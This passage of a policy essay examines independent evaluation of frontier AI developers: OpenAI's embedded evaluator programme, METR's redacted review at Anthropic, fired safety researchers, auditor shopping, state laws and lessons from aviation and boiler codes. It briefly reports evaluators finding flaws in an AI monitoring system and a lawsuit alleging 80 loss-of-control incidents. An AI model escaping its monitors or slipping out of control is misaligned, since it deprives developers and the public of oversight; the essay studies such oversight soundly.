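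OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its choice of four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, goes some way towards meeting the second condition, but the fifth is more of a problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list.

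Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and he thinks its partners are credible, but he finds that it does not meet Altman's promise.

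Some limits on access are reasonable. Evaluators move between competing companies, and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that developers fear evaluators could take secrets with them. But requiring evaluators to go through OpenAI before talking to an unlisted employee also lets the company see who has approached them. This will discourage the employees whose information OpenAI would least like outsiders to hear from coming forward.

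### METR's reading of Anthropic's threshold

Between August and October 2026, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Under this arrangement, which was separate from the embedded programme, it could use data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty.

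A share of 80% would make automated research a major reason for the acceleration, as Anthropic's threshold of doubled AI progress requires. Whether progress has doubled is unsettled, because a factor of two lies well inside METR's range. More data would narrow that range, but an interpreter would still have to decide whether progress on well-defined tasks counts as "AI progress", and whether the eighteen months or so after March 2024 are the right baseline.

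METR employees have come close to answering these questions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as reading the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

METR's formal position is more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic is free to disagree, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands under its policy.

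Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

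This is a serious argument, and it would apply even to a company with no commercial motive. It also means that the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking its reasons. METR at least had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. CNA reports that in an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. A reader of that summary can't tell whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

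### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's account, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in early October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni denied sharing company secrets.

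OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

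Other employees can't verify OpenAI's account either, and even if it is correct, they may decide that talking to evaluators is risky. The AI Evaluator Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who help them. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before an evaluation starts, would protect employees and the company's secrets.

### Whether outside findings change decisions

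The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the largest study of the question. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

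They then looked for a specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%, because a company can fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the flaw. For example, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities they found that affected its production safeguards. A general statement like that might not meet the study's definition, and METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The remaining 25 findings could also overstate outsiders' influence, because a company may already have known about a problem and planned to fix it. The study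 is therefore better evidence that the public can't see whether evaluations matter than it is evidence that evaluations don't matter.

Requiring companies to reply publicly to every significant finding would make the evaluator's influence much easier to measure. Companies could reject a finding but would have to explain why, and the evaluator could check any fix they claimed to have made.

### Who pays and who chooses

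California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being cautious because they hope companies will invite them back (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). This applies even to evaluators who take no fee. METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it needs access to their unreleased models and uses their products for free. It also shares an office building with some AI company staff, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

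A company that can choose its evaluator has a further advantage. Suppose that three auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and that their mistakes are independent. A company that can go to each in turn, and publish only a favourable report, raises its chance of getting the model through from 20% to about 49% (1 − 0.8³), even if all three auditors are honest. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for a rating. She suggests that companies and governments pool the money for evaluations, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Pooling would remove the pressure created by the fee, but the company would still control access unless somebody else also assigned the evaluator.

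Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules against shopping for auditors, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Their four AI Assurance Levels tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
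|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, which still relies heavily on what the company provides | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
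| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels are useful because the word "audited" could otherwise describe four days with a model or three months inside a company. But a high level describes only the depth of the inspection, and two auditors with complete access could still disagree about what "acceptable" means. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would gain work from it. That is hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen organisations, and it is a good reason to include people from other industries in any body that accredits auditors.

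### Audit laws and the White House Accord

An Illinois law, SB 315, addressed outside audits of frontier developers, so NPR was probably too sweeping when it said in September 2026 that no law mandated outside evaluation. Even a compulsory audit does not necessarily change who interprets the standard. To judge whether Larkfield followed its framework, an auditor has to know what "robust" means there. If the auditor accepts Larkfield's definition, the audit shows only that the company did what it thought it had promised.

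California began with rules for auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither law settles whether developers must admit embedded evaluators or what counts as an adequate audit. Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations on both questions by November.

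SB 813 began as a more radical proposal. According to The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the 2025 version would have let private bodies licensed by the state's attorney general set standards, and would have shielded developers that met them from tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. That would have given a private interpreter real power, though mostly to protect companies. If the body had read "adequate" too generously, people harmed by the model might have been unable to challenge that reading in court.

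In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Because the Accord is voluntary, each company can choose its auditor and has no legal duty to accept the findings. The Accord has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November programme partly as a way to meet its Accord commitments.

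In the same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case reaches a judgment, a court may decide what precautions the company was obliged to take. Its ruling would be binding, unlike an evaluator's findings, but would come long after the event. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would also create a market for independent verification and draw experts out of the companies. A larger supply of experts would help with competence, and also with independence if the companies were not their only customers.

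### Aircraft engineers who act for the regulator

American aviation has long relied on manufacturers' employees to interpret safety standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to decide on its behalf whether a design complies with its rules. These engineers have the competence, access and authority to make binding decisions, but their employer wants the aircraft approved.

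The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to the agency. Under rules it adopted in 2005, a company such as Boeing could instead run its own unit, choose the members and have them report to company managers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The House of Representatives transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded perceived potential undue pressure,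 and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure and concluded that the FAA had not fully understood how MCAS had changed during development. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, so moving every decision to the FAA would not have fully solved the problem.

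Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the members of a company's unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit was better protected, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

Embedded AI evaluators are in almost the opposite position. They don't work for the developer, but their findings aren't binding. A government could combine the strengths of both arrangements by treating some of an embedded evaluator's findings, such as that a filter is not "robust", as the regulator's own, and by preventing the developer from choosing or removing the evaluator. The aviation law also protects the people inside the company who do the checking, while current agreements protect AI evaluators much less clearly.

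### The boiler code's questions and answers

Steam boilers used to explode often. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon wrote rules for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a general code about ten years after the explosion, and many states later made it law.

When a clause is unclear, anyone can send ASME's committee a written question. The committee answers in general terms, often with only "yes" or "no", and publishes the question and answer without naming whoever asked. It explains what the text requires but does not approve anyone's boiler. If the wording doesn't match what the committee meant, the committee also revises the wording. A separate inspector, employed by an insurer or a public authority rather than the manufacturer, checks the boiler.

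This system has also gone wrong. In the early 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. An executive of its dominant competitor, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He helped draft a question to ASME about such delays, and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a reply suggesting that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that ASME was liable under competition law. The committee members were competent and could reply on ASME's letterhead, but no outsider had checked what one of them stood to gain.

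### Could AI decisions become precedents?

A precedent is an earlier decision that guides later ones. In an invented ruling on Larkfield's framework, modelled on the boiler code, the question might be, "Does 'meaningful help' include finding and organising published information that a novice would probably not have gathered?" The reply might be, "Yes, if it makes the novice substantially more likely to complete a necessary step." The next committee would still have to apply "substantially", but would not have to reargue whether public information can count.

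OpenAI already treats its High ratings in biology as precedents for later models. A company should be free to repeat its own cautious decisions, but they should not all be binding. If adding safeguards to one model required adding them to every similar model, managers would have a reason not to add them the first time. A company's lenient decisions would be even worse as precedents, for the reason Lakatos gave when he warned against relying on the case law of a corrupted tradition. Binding rulings should come from a body that does not profit from the outcome.

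Confidentiality is a harder problem, because people can follow a precedent only if they know the facts well enough to tell whether the new case is similar. They can't tell if they read only that an evaluator found a model below a threshold, with the evidence redacted. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator or accredited auditors could then compare cases in private. The public would have to trust them, but at least several people could read the same file and disagree about it.

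Rapid change affects some precedents much more than others. A ruling that an 80% success rate on a set of tests does not show High capability may be useless within months, because new models will be better and may have seen the questions. UK AISI describes independent evaluations as snapshots of a given system. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A ruling on whether saving a novice's time counts as help can last longer, because it concerns the purpose of the standard, which changes less often than the models do.

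Precedents also need a shared text. ASME can answer a question once for every manufacturer because they all use the same code. Anthropic's "significantly help" and OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" are different phrases in documents that each company can revise, so a ruling on one phrase is of little use in interpreting the other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the lack of technical standards for evaluations makes their designs inconsistent and their results hard to compare.

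The European Code of Practice is the best existing candidate, because several leading developers have signed the same text and the AI Office can enforce the law behind it. The Office could publish short, anonymous answers about what words such as "adequate" and "acceptable" mean, set a review date for each, and have the scientific panel check the drafts for technical errors. It could begin with questions that don't require disclosing secrets, such as whether 15 business days can be "adequate" time for an outside evaluation. Questions about dangerous biology would take longer, because even a well-phrased question may reveal what a model can do.
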